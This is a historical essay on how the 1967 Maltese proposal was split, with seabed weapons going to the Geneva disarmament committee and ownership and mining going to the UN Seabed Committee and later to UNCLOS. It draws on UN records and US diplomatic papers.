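# Separating seabed arms control from law-of-the-sea and common-heritage negotiations

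## Which seabed questions were under negotiation in the late 1960s, and in which bodies?

The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal belt. It originated in a proposal Malta made to the United Nations in August 1967 to keep the deep seabed free of weapons and share its mineral wealth, under one treaty and one agency. Governments split the proposal and sent the weapons question to a disarmament committee in Geneva, whose work produced the 1971 treaty. Other bodies negotiated ownership, boundaries and mining until states adopted the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) in 1982.

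### The zones of the sea

Maritime law divides the ocean into zones, most of which start from the baseline. The baseline is normally the low-water line along the coast, according to *Baseline Provisions of the 1958 Convention on the Territorial Sea*. Distances are in nautical miles, about 1.85 kilometres each.

The territorial sea is next to the coast, and the coastal state is sovereign over its water, the air above and the seabed below. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through it, meaning passage that does not harm the coastal state's peace or security. Foreign aircraft have no such right. In the contiguous zone, which comes next, the state is not sovereign but may act against smugglers and others who break its customs, tax, immigration or health rules. The high seas, further out, are open to everyone.

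The continental shelf is a zone of seabed only. The coastal state controls the oil, gas and minerals in it, while the water overhead keeps its own status. For a state with a territorial sea of 3 miles, a cross-section running out from the beach looked like this in the late 1960s:

| Miles from the baseline | Water | Seabed underneath |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Territorial sea: the coastal state is sovereign | The coastal state is sovereign here too |
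| 3 to 12 | Contiguous zone: high seas with limited policing powers for the coastal state | Continental shelf: the coastal state controls the resources |
| Beyond 12 | High seas: open to every state | Continental shelf out to an uncertain edge, then the deep seabed, with no agreed owner |

### Why the limits were unsettled

These rules came from a 1958 conference in Geneva, where 86 states drew up four conventions, covering the territorial sea and contiguous zone, the high seas, fishing, and the continental shelf. All four were in force by March 1966, according to the International Law Commission's *Law of the sea*, but two of them had large gaps.

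The UK Foreign Office's *Convention on the Territorial Sea and the Contiguous Zone* (1965), the British printing of the first of the four 1958 conventions, describes the territorial sea as "a belt of sea" next to the coast. The 1958 delegates limited the contiguous zone to 12 miles from the baseline but did not agree on how wide the territorial sea could be. A second conference, with 88 states, met in 1960 to settle that width and the limits of fishing zones, but it adopted no substantive proposal on either.

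So states made their own claims. A United Nations history (1998) traces the 3-mile limit, which the big naval powers held to, to the supposed range of a cannon on the shore in the eighteenth century. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and several East European countries, among others, claimed 12 miles soon after the Second World War. Chile, Peru and Ecuador claimed rights out to 200 miles, mainly to keep foreign fishing fleets away. By the time UNCLOS negotiations opened in 1973, 25 states claimed 3 miles, 66 claimed 12, eight claimed 200, and 15 claimed between 4 and 10. The history gives no comparable count for 1967, but the 3-, 12- and 200-mile limits all had supporters by then.

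The difference between a 3-mile and a 12-mile territorial sea mattered most in straits. The Strait of Hormuz is 21 miles wide. If the states on both shores claim 3 miles, that leaves a 15-mile corridor of high seas down the middle, which warships and aircraft may use freely. If both claim 12, the corridor disappears, so a submarine in innocent passage must surface and show its flag, and an aircraft needs permission to fly over. *Memorandum From Robert Osgood of the National Security Council Staff*, sent in June 1969 to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security assistant, states that a general 12-mile limit would affect 116 straits in this way, about a dozen of them very important.

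The continental shelf had the opposite defect, in that it was defined but had no fixed outer limit. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Continental Shelf* (1958) extends the shelf to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever the depth still allows exploitation of the seabed's resources. Better drilling equipment could therefore enlarge a country's shelf without a treaty amendment. Read literally, the rule might one day let coastal states divide the entire ocean floor among themselves, leaving no deep seabed to share.

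The American lawyer Haight disputed that reading in *Ad Hoc Committee on Sea-Bed and Ocean Floor*, pointing out that the same article covers only areas "adjacent to the coast", which rules out a shelf reaching to mid-ocean. Haight still wanted a wide shelf, and thought the United States already had exclusive rights down to the foot of the continental slope, where the land mass gives way to the ocean basin, generally at a depth of about 2,500 metres or more. The oil industry and the Department of the Interior also favoured a wide shelf. According to Osgood, the US Department of Defense wanted a narrow one because American devices for tracking submarines worked best on the continental slope, and foreign states with wide shelves might try to exclude them. The US government therefore entered the seabed talks without a settled view of where the deep seabed began.

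### The questions and the bodies that handled them

Five questions were open at the same time: weapons on the seabed, the boundary and ownership of the deep seabed, the revenue from mining it, the width of the territorial sea (with passage through straits), and fishing rights. Governments grouped them differently. In 1969, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State (Stevenson)* put boundary and ownership under one heading and added two items, a dispute with Chile, Ecuador and Peru and the rules for marine research. Stevenson wanted each item kept separate from the others.

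The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, handled the question of seabed weapons. It was renamed the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD) on 26 August 1969. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1969) lists 17 states that took part from the start of that year: four members of NATO, five of the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither alliance. France, the eighteenth member, had never taken up its seat. Eight more states joined that summer after long discussions between the co-chairmen, who wanted a better geographic and political balance but also a committee small enough to negotiate.

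The seabed was at first a minor item in the committee. The August 1968 agenda listed it under "other collateral measures", well below nuclear disarmament. In 1969 the committee held 54 formal meetings and some informal ones without records. Any member could table a paper or propose a change, and Brazil, Canada, Nigeria and Sweden did so on the seabed. But the co-chairmen controlled the text. They submitted a joint draft on 7 October, heard objections, and on 30 October submitted a revision with the amendments they had both accepted, so in practice each superpower had a veto over every line.

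The UN Seabed Committee in New York handled questions about ownership of the deep seabed and revenue from mining. It began in 1968 as an ad hoc body of 35 states. Haight counts seven from Africa, five from Asia, six from Latin America, six communist countries and eleven that counted as Western. In December 1968 the General Assembly replaced it with a standing committee of 42. The resolution, *Examination of the question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes*, gave the new committee four main subjects to study: legal principles for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, ways of exploiting the resources there for the benefit of mankind, scientific research, and pollution. The committee was not asked to decide where national jurisdiction ended, although much of its work depended on that limit. It could also study how to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes, but it had to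 take account of the disarmament talks under way elsewhere.

The Seabed Committee's members were chosen on different principles from those of the Geneva committee. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of the Sea-Bed* (1969) lists a fair geographical spread, a balance between technically developed and developing countries, and attention to landlocked as well as coastal states. In principle, a third of each regional group was to rotate every two years, and any UN member could attend as an observer and join the debate. Eighteen states sat on both this committee and the enlarged Geneva one. Malta, Chile, Peru and El Salvador sat only on the Seabed Committee, so Malta, which had first raised the subject, had no seat on the committee that negotiated the weapons treaty.

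The Seabed Committee worked through two sub-committees, one legal and one economic and technical, to which all 42 members belonged. It sought consensus, but the committee and its sub-committees met 65 times in 1969 without agreeing on specific recommendations on any matter of substance. The United States preferred this slow process to majority voting. A year earlier Sisco, in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Sisco)*, had warned that decisions by "numerical majorities" would openly split developing and advanced countries.

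The First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for political and security questions, decided by majority vote, and every UN member had one vote. It handled both tracks, debating the reports of the Seabed Committee and the Geneva committee. It could not easily draft a treaty, but it could embarrass those who did and pass resolutions that the industrial countries disliked. In December 1969 it adopted four resolutions on the seabed. The law firm Nossaman, Waters, Scott, Krueger & Riordan (1969) wrote to officers of the American Bar Association that the voting showed a noteworthy "polarization" between developed and undeveloped countries. That autumn the State Department's *Circular Airgram CA-4850 From the Department of State to Multiple Posts* (1969) had told American embassies that Washington wanted the Seabed Committee to remain the centre of substantive debate and did not want the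 Assembly to work out agreements by itself.

No UN body was negotiating the width of the territorial sea, passage through straits or the related fishing rules in 1968 and 1969. American and Soviet officials worked on them privately. Summaries in the State Department's *Oceans Policy* show that the two sides provisionally agreed on two articles in July 1968 and had a draft of a third in December. The first limited the territorial sea to 12 miles, the second protected free passage through and over straits, and the third gave coastal states certain fishing preferences beyond 12 miles.

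The two governments deliberately tied the three articles together. Osgood explained that a country already claiming 12 miles gained nothing from the first two, so the fishing article had to give it a reason to sign. This is issue linkage, which means negotiating several subjects together so that a country can concede on one in exchange for a gain on another. By the time of Stevenson's memorandum, the United States had given the draft to about 30 countries and hoped for a new law-of-the-sea conference. It was also trying to settle a separate fishing dispute with Chile, Ecuador and Peru. Peru had seized American tuna boats inside its 200-mile limit, and Osgood feared that a generous settlement of that dispute would tempt other countries to reject the fishing article.

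On 17 December 1970, the General Assembly combined the subjects of the private talks and the Seabed Committee's work by deciding to convene a conference in 1973 on the whole law of the sea, from the deep seabed to straits and fishing. It enlarged the Seabed Committee to 86 members and told it to prepare the drafts. Ten days earlier, the Assembly had approved the finished weapons treaty by 104 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists.

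### The two tracks, August 1967 to May 1972

| Arms track | Law-of-the-sea track |
|---|---|
| August 1967: Malta proposes a ban on military use of the deep seabed | August 1967: Malta proposes, in the same document, to share the deep seabed's wealth |
| August 1968: the Geneva committee lists the seabed on its agenda | December 1967: the Assembly creates the ad hoc Seabed Committee |
| March 1969: the Soviet Union tables a draft treaty | July 1968: US and Soviet officials draft articles on the 12-mile limit and straits |
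| May 1969: the United States tables a rival draft | December 1968: the Assembly creates the standing Seabed Committee |
| October 1969: the co-chairmen submit a joint draft, then a revision | October 1969: the United States canvasses governments about a new conference |
| 7 December 1970: the Assembly approves the treaty | 17 December 1970: the Assembly calls a conference for 1973 |
| 11 February 1971: the treaty opens for signature | 1971: the enlarged Seabed Committee starts preparing the conference |
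| 18 May 1972: the treaty enters into force | May 1972: preparations continue |

The finished treaty is narrow. Article I, in NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971), bars parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor beyond the 12-mile "seabed zone". It also bars them from placing launching installations or other structures there that are built specifically to store, test or use such weapons, and from helping another state do any of these things. Within the 12 miles, the ban applies to other states but not to the coastal state, and it does not cover the seabed beneath the coastal state's territorial waters. The treaty does not prohibit conventional weapons anywhere on the seabed, the submarine-tracking devices that the Pentagon wanted to protect, or submarines carrying nuclear missiles through the water above.

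## What did Malta propose in 1967, and why did it treat weapons and minerals together?

### The note of 17 August 1967

In its *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967), the Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations argued that states had left the deep seabed alone only because they could not reach it. New techniques were changing that. Malta expected fixed military installations to be built on the ocean floor and a few advanced countries to use up resources that could have benefited the whole world.

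Malta therefore asked the General Assembly to declare the seabed "a common heritage of mankind" and to start at once on a treaty with four principles:

- No state may appropriate the seabed beyond the limits of present national jurisdiction.
- States must explore it in keeping with the principles and purposes of the UN Charter.
- States must use and exploit it with the aim of safeguarding the interests of mankind, and the net financial benefits must go primarily to the development of poor countries.
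- The seabed must serve peaceful purposes only, in perpetuity.

The treaty would also create an international agency with jurisdiction over the seabed "as a trustee for all countries", managing it on their behalf without owning it. The agency would regulate, supervise and control all activities there and ensure that they complied with the treaty. It would therefore oversee both mining and compliance with the rule on peaceful use.

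The memorandum did not specify where national jurisdiction ended or define "peaceful purposes". Because the 1958 definition of the continental shelf had no fixed outer limit, nobody could map the proposed area. Malta's concern about military installations in general suggests that it meant demilitarization, which would go well beyond the ban on weapons of mass destruction that states accepted in 1971.

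The phrase "common heritage" predated Malta's proposal. In July 1967, more than 2,000 lawyers and judges at the World Peace Through Law Conference called the high seas "the common heritage of all mankind". They urged the UN General Assembly to proclaim that the non-fishery resources of the high seas, and the seabed beyond the continental shelf, belonged to the United Nations. Malta applied the phrase only to the seabed and proposed placing it under a trustee instead of giving the United Nations ownership.

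Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, deliberately avoided the word "property". He explained that under Roman law an owner could misuse a thing as well as use it, Elisabeth Mann Borgese reports in her introduction to *The Common Heritage* (1975), a collection of his speeches. In October 1968 Pardo gave a fuller definition of common heritage. Those who shared the heritage would have access to it under rules that conserved it, and they would divide the benefits fairly. Nobody could split it up without everyone's consent. Its use would have to be peaceful, because military use could damage what everyone shared.

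### Pardo's argument of 1 November 1967

Pardo presented the item to the First Committee in a speech that filled a morning meeting and continued after lunch. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) records verbatim the morning portion, in which he made most of his case.

Pardo began by describing how the deep seabed was becoming accessible. Companies were then pumping offshore oil only in water up to 100 metres deep, but semi-submersible rigs could already drill in 350 metres. Engineers were building small glass-hulled submarines for depths of more than 7,000 metres, and he expected them to be in service within two years. The US government's annual spending on oceanography had risen in a decade from $29 million to nearly $500 million.

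Pardo then argued that the seabed is land and that international law allows a state to acquire unowned land by occupying it. The more remote the land, the less control the state has to show. In 1933 an international court had accepted the colonization of part of Greenland as effective occupation of the whole island. He thought the open-ended 1958 definition of the continental shelf made matters worse. Shigeru Oda, a Japanese law professor, read it literally and concluded that coastal states could divide all the submerged land in the world along lines midway between them. The owners of small islands such as Clipperton and Easter Island would then receive millions of square miles.

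Pardo thought that what governments did mattered more than what lawyers wrote. The United States had already leased tracts under several hundred fathoms of water (a fathom is about 1.8 metres), and the Department of the Interior had advised that its leasing authority extended as far out as technology could handle the depth. In 1964 the North Sea states had divided their seabed with little regard for the deep trench that separates Norway's geological shelf from the others. Pardo warned poor coastal states not to hope for much from a worldwide division of this kind. He thought it an "utter illusion" that advanced countries would leave a rich deposit alone because it lay in the share of a state that could not exploit it.

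Pardo said he would have preferred to avoid the military aspects, but he raised them because security concerns might determine how governments responded whether or not he mentioned them. The ocean floor offers good shelter from a nuclear blast. A country might put anti-missile systems on undersea mountain ranges, move nuclear missiles around near the bottom where nobody could find them, or install devices to track missile submarines. Those submarines stabilized the nuclear balance because each side knew that the other's would survive a first strike, and tracking devices could remove that assurance.

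Pardo then returned to the question of territory. Several countries had the technology, so he expected each to hurry to occupy the best sites before the others did. Installations need protection against spying and harassment, so the occupying state would almost inevitably proclaim jurisdiction over the floor around them and the water above. Pardo thought such a state might argue that sovereignty over land includes control of the air above it, that the sea is the "atmosphere" of the ocean floor, and that whoever owns the floor therefore has a claim to the sea. The 1958 convention expressly protected the high seas above the shelf, but Pardo expected the need to control traffic near a military base to outweigh the text. He quoted an unnamed expert as saying that within ten years "we will carve out rather large chunks of the ocean" and shut other nations out.

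He compared the result to the nineteenth-century scramble for Africa and Asia, and said the hope of dominating the world from the seabed would drive countries to claim it "even more than the search for wealth".

On this reasoning, neither half of the Maltese proposal is enough by itself. A weapons ban alone would let states go on claiming the seabed for its oil and metals, until it became national territory that they had merely promised not to arm. If the treaty only prohibited ownership, states would still have a military motive to break it, which Pardo thought was stronger than the economic one. Pardo did not put it this way that morning, but the argument follows from his account of the causes and explains why he wanted one treaty.

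Pardo also wanted a single agency because of pollution, chiefly the dumping of radioactive waste, which takes up roughly fifteen paragraphs of the record. Soviet scientists had found strontium-90 and caesium-137 in equatorial Atlantic water at five to six times the average level for that ocean, and at fourteen times the average at a depth of 1,000 metres. French experts, however, were satisfied with seven years of discharges into the Rhône. An expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency had recommended an international register of dumping sites, but Pardo could not find out whether one existed. Other UN agencies dealt with oil from ships, fisheries, seafarers' working conditions and ocean science, but none had authority over the whole. Pardo concluded that technical bodies with partial mandates could not keep states from claiming the seabed, and that all of them had carefully avoided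 the political question.

### The mineral estimates and what became of them

The economic side of the speech relied heavily on manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. Pardo took his figures from *The Mineral Resources of the Sea*, a 1965 book by John Mero.

| Metal | Estimated tons in Pacific nodules | Years of supply at the 1960 rate of use | Years of known reserves on land |
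|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion | 400,000 | 100 |
| Aluminium | 43 billion | 20,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion | 150,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 7.9 billion | 6,000 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion | 200,000 | 40 |

Pardo wrongly described Mero's calculation as conservative. He cited estimates of the total tonnage of nodules in the Pacific that ranged from 90 billion to 1,700 billion tons. Mero's figure for manganese alone is four times the lower estimate, so it must depend on a total much nearer the upper one.

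Mero also estimated that a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100. An operation large enough to supply all the nickel used in the United States would also yield twice the country's consumption of cobalt and three times its consumption of manganese. Pardo thought this threatened poor countries that export minerals, because unrestricted mining would cap prices and shrink their markets. Those countries stood to lose even if they had no interest in the seabed itself, so they had a reason to want an agency that could control output as well as share out revenue.

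Pardo called commercial exploitation "imminent" and pointed to a prototype mining submersible being built to work at depths of up to 4,000 metres. But in March 1970 he acknowledged that nobody had yet mined nodules commercially, though in 1972 he still expected commercial mining far from the coast by the end of the decade. Two decades after the speech, Broadus (1987) wrote that the size and timing of any new mineral supplies from the seabed were still uncertain. A Greenpeace (2026) study of how states might share the proceeds still relied on projections of what six mines would earn.

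Pardo noted that US offshore oil production rose from about 25 million barrels in 1947 to 240 million in 1965, and he expected drilling to move into deeper water. By the time of Broadus's review, offshore oil and gas brought in about $80 billion a year, nearly as much as the world market for all the other materials the seabed might supply, whether produced on land or at sea. But the known offshore oil lay in the continental margins, where coastal states were extending their claims, so little of this money was likely to reach an agency for the deep seabed.

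The military forecasts have not come true either. *The Continental Shelf*, a chapter in *The IMLI Manual on International Maritime Law*, notes that the permanent bases and missile batteries of Pardo's speech "may not yet have materialized". The 1971 treaty cannot be the whole explanation, because it permits conventional bases and those did not appear either. Pardo probably overestimated how much navies wanted fixed positions on the ocean floor. His claim that governments had to settle everything at once depends on when such positions would appear, but his argument about what they would lead to does not.

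### The closing proposals and the first reactions

Pardo made his formal proposals in the afternoon. As Borgese summarises them, the Assembly should declare the seabed and its resources a common heritage of mankind, draw up principles for activities there, and then negotiate a treaty to fix the limits of the international area and create an agency to run it. Odunton (2012) adds that poor countries were to get preference in any financial benefits, and traces two articles of UNCLOS to the speech. Pardo described the agency as a long-term objective and proposed a wider jurisdiction for it than in the August note, covering "the oceans and the ocean floor". For the moment he asked only that the chairman gather a group of delegations to draft a resolution.

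Pardo opened his speech by reading out complaints that a member of the US House of Representatives had already made about the proposal. The congressman called it "premature" and asked who had put Malta up to it, suggesting that the country might be "the sounding board for the British". He thought existing law was reasonable and argued that new legal barriers would deter investors before anyone had developed the resources. Pardo replied that Malta had taken no advice from any other country, and that governments should consider the matter before events became irreversible.

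Some American politicians had been thinking along similar lines to Malta. Senator Claiborne Pell recalled in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1774th Meeting* (1970) that he had brought proposals on the ocean floor to the Senate in the autumn of 1967. In July 1966 President Johnson had warned against a race to grab the land under the high seas, and had called the ocean bottoms "the legacy of all human beings". The US delegation nevertheless did not take up Malta's treaty, and instead proposed a committee to study the scientific and legal questions, modelled on the UN committee on outer space. *The Role of International Organization in Ocean Development* reports that some governments thought the Maltese move premature. A study committee suited governments of that opinion, and the Assembly created one in December 1967.

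By 13 November, forty delegations had signed up to speak. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1526th Meeting* (1967) records that afternoon's speeches, which were friendly to Malta but favored different approaches.

Palewski of France welcomed the item and divided it into two problems, peaceful use and the exploitation of resources. He dealt with peaceful use in a few sentences, saying it raised "the whole question of arms control", and gave far more of the speech to resources: where national jurisdiction ended, what law already applied to the seabed, and how exploitation could serve mankind. Akwei of Ghana wanted the Assembly to adopt the principles of no national sovereignty, common heritage and peaceful use before any committee began work. He also agreed with Pardo that the world would need a new agency with wide powers, though Ghana would wait for further studies before committing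 itself. Dosunmu of Nigeria favoured collective exploitation for the benefit of the world community, but worried that a new body would duplicate work already in progress.

Reyes of Chile supported both halves of the proposal after making sure that neither would affect the 200-mile claim that Chile had declared jointly with Ecuador and Peru in 1952. Malta agreed that the Spanish title of the item should refer to present national "jurisdictions" in the plural, so that no single limit would bind everyone. Malta had also softened the title from "Declaration and treaty" in the August note to "Examination of the question" in the committee.

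When the UN General Assembly considered the draft resolution in December, one delegate insisted that landlocked developing countries had equal rights in the seabed and its resources. Outside government, the bishops of the Lambeth Conference endorsed Malta's principles together in 1968, according to the Anglican Communion's *Conservation of the Seabed*.

### Did weapons and ownership have to go together?

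Pardo was right that military use can produce territorial claims. A missile site on the open ocean floor would need a guarded perimeter, which would amount to a claim. But banning such sites would remove that reason for claiming the floor without any rule on ownership. States could still claim the seabed for its oil and metals. To treat those claims as a weapons problem, Pardo has to assume that a state will eventually arm whatever floor it owns. A treaty can forbid weapons regardless of who owns the territory, as Latin American governments had just done by agreeing to keep nuclear weapons out of their own territory in the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

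Outer space was an awkward precedent for Malta because it showed that states could agree on a weapons rule before settling the boundary of the area it covered. Pardo cited outer space as an area that states had already reserved for peaceful purposes, and the space treaty did combine limits on weapons with a rule against national appropriation. But Reyes reminded the committee that the Assembly had passed a resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit in 1963, three years before it approved the treaty. Akwei noted that states had concluded the treaty without agreeing on a definition of outer space.

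Palewski thought the comparison with space tempting but false, because a large body of law already applied to the sea. His objection points to the closest link between the two subjects, which is that a weapons ban beginning where national jurisdiction ends cannot operate until states agree where that is. The ban does not depend on who owns the deep seabed or who receives the revenue. Negotiators could avoid waiting for agreement on jurisdiction if they found a boundary for the weapons ban that did not decide anything else.

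Malta's argument from inspection is stronger than its argument from territory. Pardo pointed out in 1967 that the devices that track submarines can also chart the migrations of fish. Two years later he told the Assembly that military and peaceful technology often differ only in the end product, or even only in its use. An agency that supervised every installation on the seabed would have a good chance of noticing a military one during its ordinary work, while a treaty on weapons alone would need some other means of inspection.

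Pardo's proposal was certainly tactical in part, most clearly in its restriction to the seabed. Borgese writes that he wanted to reform the law of the whole ocean but confined the item to the seabed because the great powers would otherwise have kept it off the agenda. Members of several delegations had told him so privately. Borgese gives no comparable account of why Pardo joined weapons to minerals. The combination offered something both to governments that cared about disarmament and to those that wanted revenue, but Pardo's reasoning about military claims is too detailed for it to have been only a tactic.

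*How one Maltese diplomat gave the world the law of the sea*, published by Malta's Foreign Ministry, calls the initiative "firstly a proposal of peace". The ministry has an interest in promoting Malta's reputation, but Pardo's record supports its reading. In 1966 he had introduced a resolution on publicizing the arms trade, which failed by two votes, and in 1967 he also campaigned in the First Committee against chemical and biological weapons. The title of the August note puts peaceful purposes before resources. The initiative can also be read as a bid for mineral wealth with disarmament added on. The speech gives this reading some support, since Pardo spent far longer on metals, oil and diving technology than on strategy. He may have done so simply because he could draw on Mero's published mineral tonnages, while navies kept their plans unpublished.

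Pardo's definition of the common heritage ruled out military use, so a government that accepted it also had to accept limits on its armed forces. But a government could support a ban on weapons and still refuse to share the minerals or submit to an international agency.

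## How and why did the weapons question move to the Geneva disarmament committee?

### Resolution 2340 and the Soviet proposal

On 18 December 1967, the General Assembly responded to Malta by adopting Resolution 2340 by 99 votes to none. The resolution set up the 35-member Ad Hoc Committee and requested a study in time for the Assembly's next autumn session. The study was to cover existing UN work and treaties on the seabed, the "scientific, technical, economic, legal and other aspects" of the item, and practical ways for states to cooperate. This list did not mention weapons, so the committee had to take them up under "other aspects", although reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes came first in the item's title.

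The United States voted for the study without a policy on seabed weapons. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) explained why in a classified history of its work under President Johnson. In 1966, a year before Malta's note, the State Department had proposed demilitarizing the seabed. The Department of Defense objected because it needed devices on the ocean floor to track submarines. ACDA then drafted a narrower ban, covering only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but other agencies found legal, military and verification problems with it. The government was still undecided in December 1967.

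According to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Study the Peaceful Uses* (1968), the committee held three sessions in 1968, two in New York (18 to 27 March and 17 June to 9 July) and one in Rio de Janeiro (19 to 30 August). It formed two working groups, one for law and one for economics and technology, but kept military questions for the full committee. It left the main discussion of them until Rio, where it spent three of its fourteen meetings on them. The committee had little to work from, because the Secretariat's paper, *The military uses of the sea-bed and the ocean floor* (United Nations, 1968), was six pages long and drew only on published material. Some delegations warned that important facts might still be unknown.

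The Soviet Union made two proposals before the Rio meeting. On 20 March its representative, Malik, suggested that the committee recommend a ban, in principle, on military use of the seabed beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. Clift, a US government official who described these events in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal in 1970, conceded that the idea had obvious appeal. On 20 June the Soviet delegation submitted a draft resolution that moved the line closer to shore, calling on all states to use the seabed beyond their territorial waters only for peaceful purposes. It also asked the Geneva disarmament committee to urgently consider a ban on military use there. The Soviet Union therefore wanted the treaty negotiated in Geneva, although it had launched its campaign in New York.

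### The American counter-proposal

US officials argued about their position during the three months between the two Soviet moves. On 14 May the Committee of Principals, a group of cabinet members and agency heads who dealt with arms control, discussed ACDA's narrower ban. The minutes, *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* (1968), are in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published series of diplomatic papers.

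Paul Nitze, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, thought the sea was a better place for American nuclear weapons than for Soviet ones, because the United States had easier access to the oceans and the Soviet Union had more land. General Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed four systems that the Pentagon was considering:

- a mobile submarine platform for intercontinental missiles
- a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the bottom
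- a three-part submersible whose middle section would stay on station
- tunnels for missiles in capsules

None of them was in the five-year development programme, but Wheeler wanted to keep the option open for the next twenty years.

William Foster, the director of ACDA, answered that it was usually easier to keep weapons out of a place than to remove them later. He also argued that a good American proposal was the best defence against complete demilitarization, which the United Nations was already discussing. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether the Soviets knew about SOSUS, the American network of listening devices on the seabed, and learned that they did. He expected a standoff if one side offered to ban weapons of mass destruction and the other offered to ban everything. The meeting ended without a decision, though the government needed at least a speech for its delegate by 17 June.

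The Pentagon still resisted in June. Nitze (1968), in *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*, told Foster it would be unwise to commit to a ban before the government knew what kind, if any, served American interests. He enclosed a draft memorandum for Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford to send to the president. In the draft, the Pentagon conceded that no weapon in its current or projected plans would fall under ACDA's ban, but it still had several objections. One was that a seabed arms agreement might produce "new and disturbing legal theories and precedents" that would affect the other seabed negotiations.

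The State Department was more worried about the coming session in New York. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach)*, Katzenbach told Nitze that the basic issue was how to "avoid a bloody nose" there. Malik had told the American delegation that he would press for complete demilitarization later that week. If the United States had nothing to offer, it might be isolated, and the Ad Hoc Committee might adopt the Soviet proposal or something like it. Katzenbach expected the Pentagon to like that outcome far less than ACDA's ban.

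Katzenbach attached the text of an offer to his memorandum. Each country would agree not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond a narrow band along its coast, and the discussions would take place "at an international forum such as" the Geneva committee. The offer combined a narrow ban with a move away from the body that was considering a broad one. Katzenbach wanted to steer the debate towards a result the United States could accept, and he did not argue in the memorandum that Geneva was better qualified.

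### How the seabed reached the Geneva agenda

In July both governments raised the seabed with the disarmament negotiators. A Soviet memorandum listed the peaceful use of the seabed among urgent measures to stop the arms race. The record of the United Nations' *First Committee, 1630th Meeting* (1968) shows that delegates debated the memorandum that autumn together with the Geneva committee's report and a nuclear test ban, while Malta's proposal was a separate agenda item. Seabed weapons therefore came before the Assembly twice in the same session, under both the seabed and disarmament items.

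On 16 July President Johnson sent a message to the Geneva committee asking it to take up arms control on the seabed. Gerard Smith, who became director of ACDA under President Nixon, forwarded the wording to Kissinger the following March with an interagency study. Johnson wanted the committee to define the "factors vital to a workable, verifiable, and effective international agreement" (Smith, 1969, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*). This was more cautious than Katzenbach's text, because it asked the committee to examine what a treaty would need and left the Pentagon free to oppose the treaty itself.

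Before it recessed at the end of August, the Geneva committee put the seabed on its provisional agenda under "other collateral measures". It chose this vague heading because the superpowers disagreed about what they would negotiate. The United States saw the subject as nuclear arms control and the Soviet Union saw it as demilitarization, so a more specific heading would have favoured one of them.

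When members of the Ad Hoc Committee argued in Rio over who should handle the military questions, supporters of Geneva could point out that the disarmament committee already had them, even though the Assembly had not yet decided anything.

### The dispute over "peaceful purposes"

By the end of the Rio session, every member of the Ad Hoc Committee had accepted that the deep seabed should be reserved exclusively for peaceful purposes. Sisco counted this as an American success and credited a formula that Rusk had worked out with Clifford. The members could all accept the phrase because they interpreted it differently.

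Many delegates took the term to rule out all military activity, but the American delegate told the committee on 23 August that it "does not preclude military activities generally". The United Nations report described this position as the view that states should remain free to carry out military activities with peaceful aims, as long as these were consistent with the UN Charter and international law.

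Supporters of the American reading argued that countries had a legitimate interest in defending themselves against existing large submarine fleets, including by placing surveillance devices on the seabed. Navies could operate freely on the high seas, and nobody was proposing to stop them, so supporters thought it illogical to let a submarine travel through the water but forbid it to rest on the bottom. They also argued that a complete ban might cover naval research ships and military cables.

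But the American definition excludes very little. Any government can say its weapons serve peaceful aims, and a nuclear missile placed on the seabed to deter an attack would meet the definition as easily as a listening device. The American delegate dealt with this by adding that limits on particular military activities would require a detailed arms control agreement. Any military activity the agreement did not prohibit would continue under the freedom of the seas and count as peaceful.

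The definition of "peaceful purposes" therefore affected the choice of forum. If the phrase meant no military use, the Assembly could state the whole rule in a declaration, which its majority could pass in New York. If it allowed military use in general, a declaration would change nothing until someone negotiated a list of prohibited weapons. The United States proposed that the Geneva committee negotiate the list and consider how to verify compliance.

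Canada took a middle position. Its delegate, Kaplan, said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1599th Meeting* (1968) that Canada strongly opposed offensive installations on the seabed but had doubts about forbidding coastal states to use the nearby seabed purely for defence. He wanted the Geneva committee to negotiate any disarmament agreement but did not object to a standing seabed committee discussing peaceful uses in general.

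### Where should a weapons ban begin?

The delegates also disagreed about which area of the seabed to cover. Malta's item covered only the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, the limit Malik had used in March. By autumn the Soviet Union insisted that the area start at the edge of territorial waters. Its delegate Mendelevich gave the reasons in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1605th Meeting* (1968).

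Mendelevich began with the continental shelf. Under the 1958 convention a coastal state has sovereign rights over the shelf's natural resources, but he argued that those rights do not extend to military matters. The convention neither permits nor forbids a state to put weapons on its own shelf, and it does not explicitly forbid one state to put them on another's. If the Assembly banned military use only beyond "national jurisdiction", governments would conclude that the shelf was open for weapons. This exemption would have no clear limit, because the shelf had no fixed outer edge. It would also cover the only part of the seabed where countries could yet build installations, so a ban confined to the deeper areas would be "purely academic".

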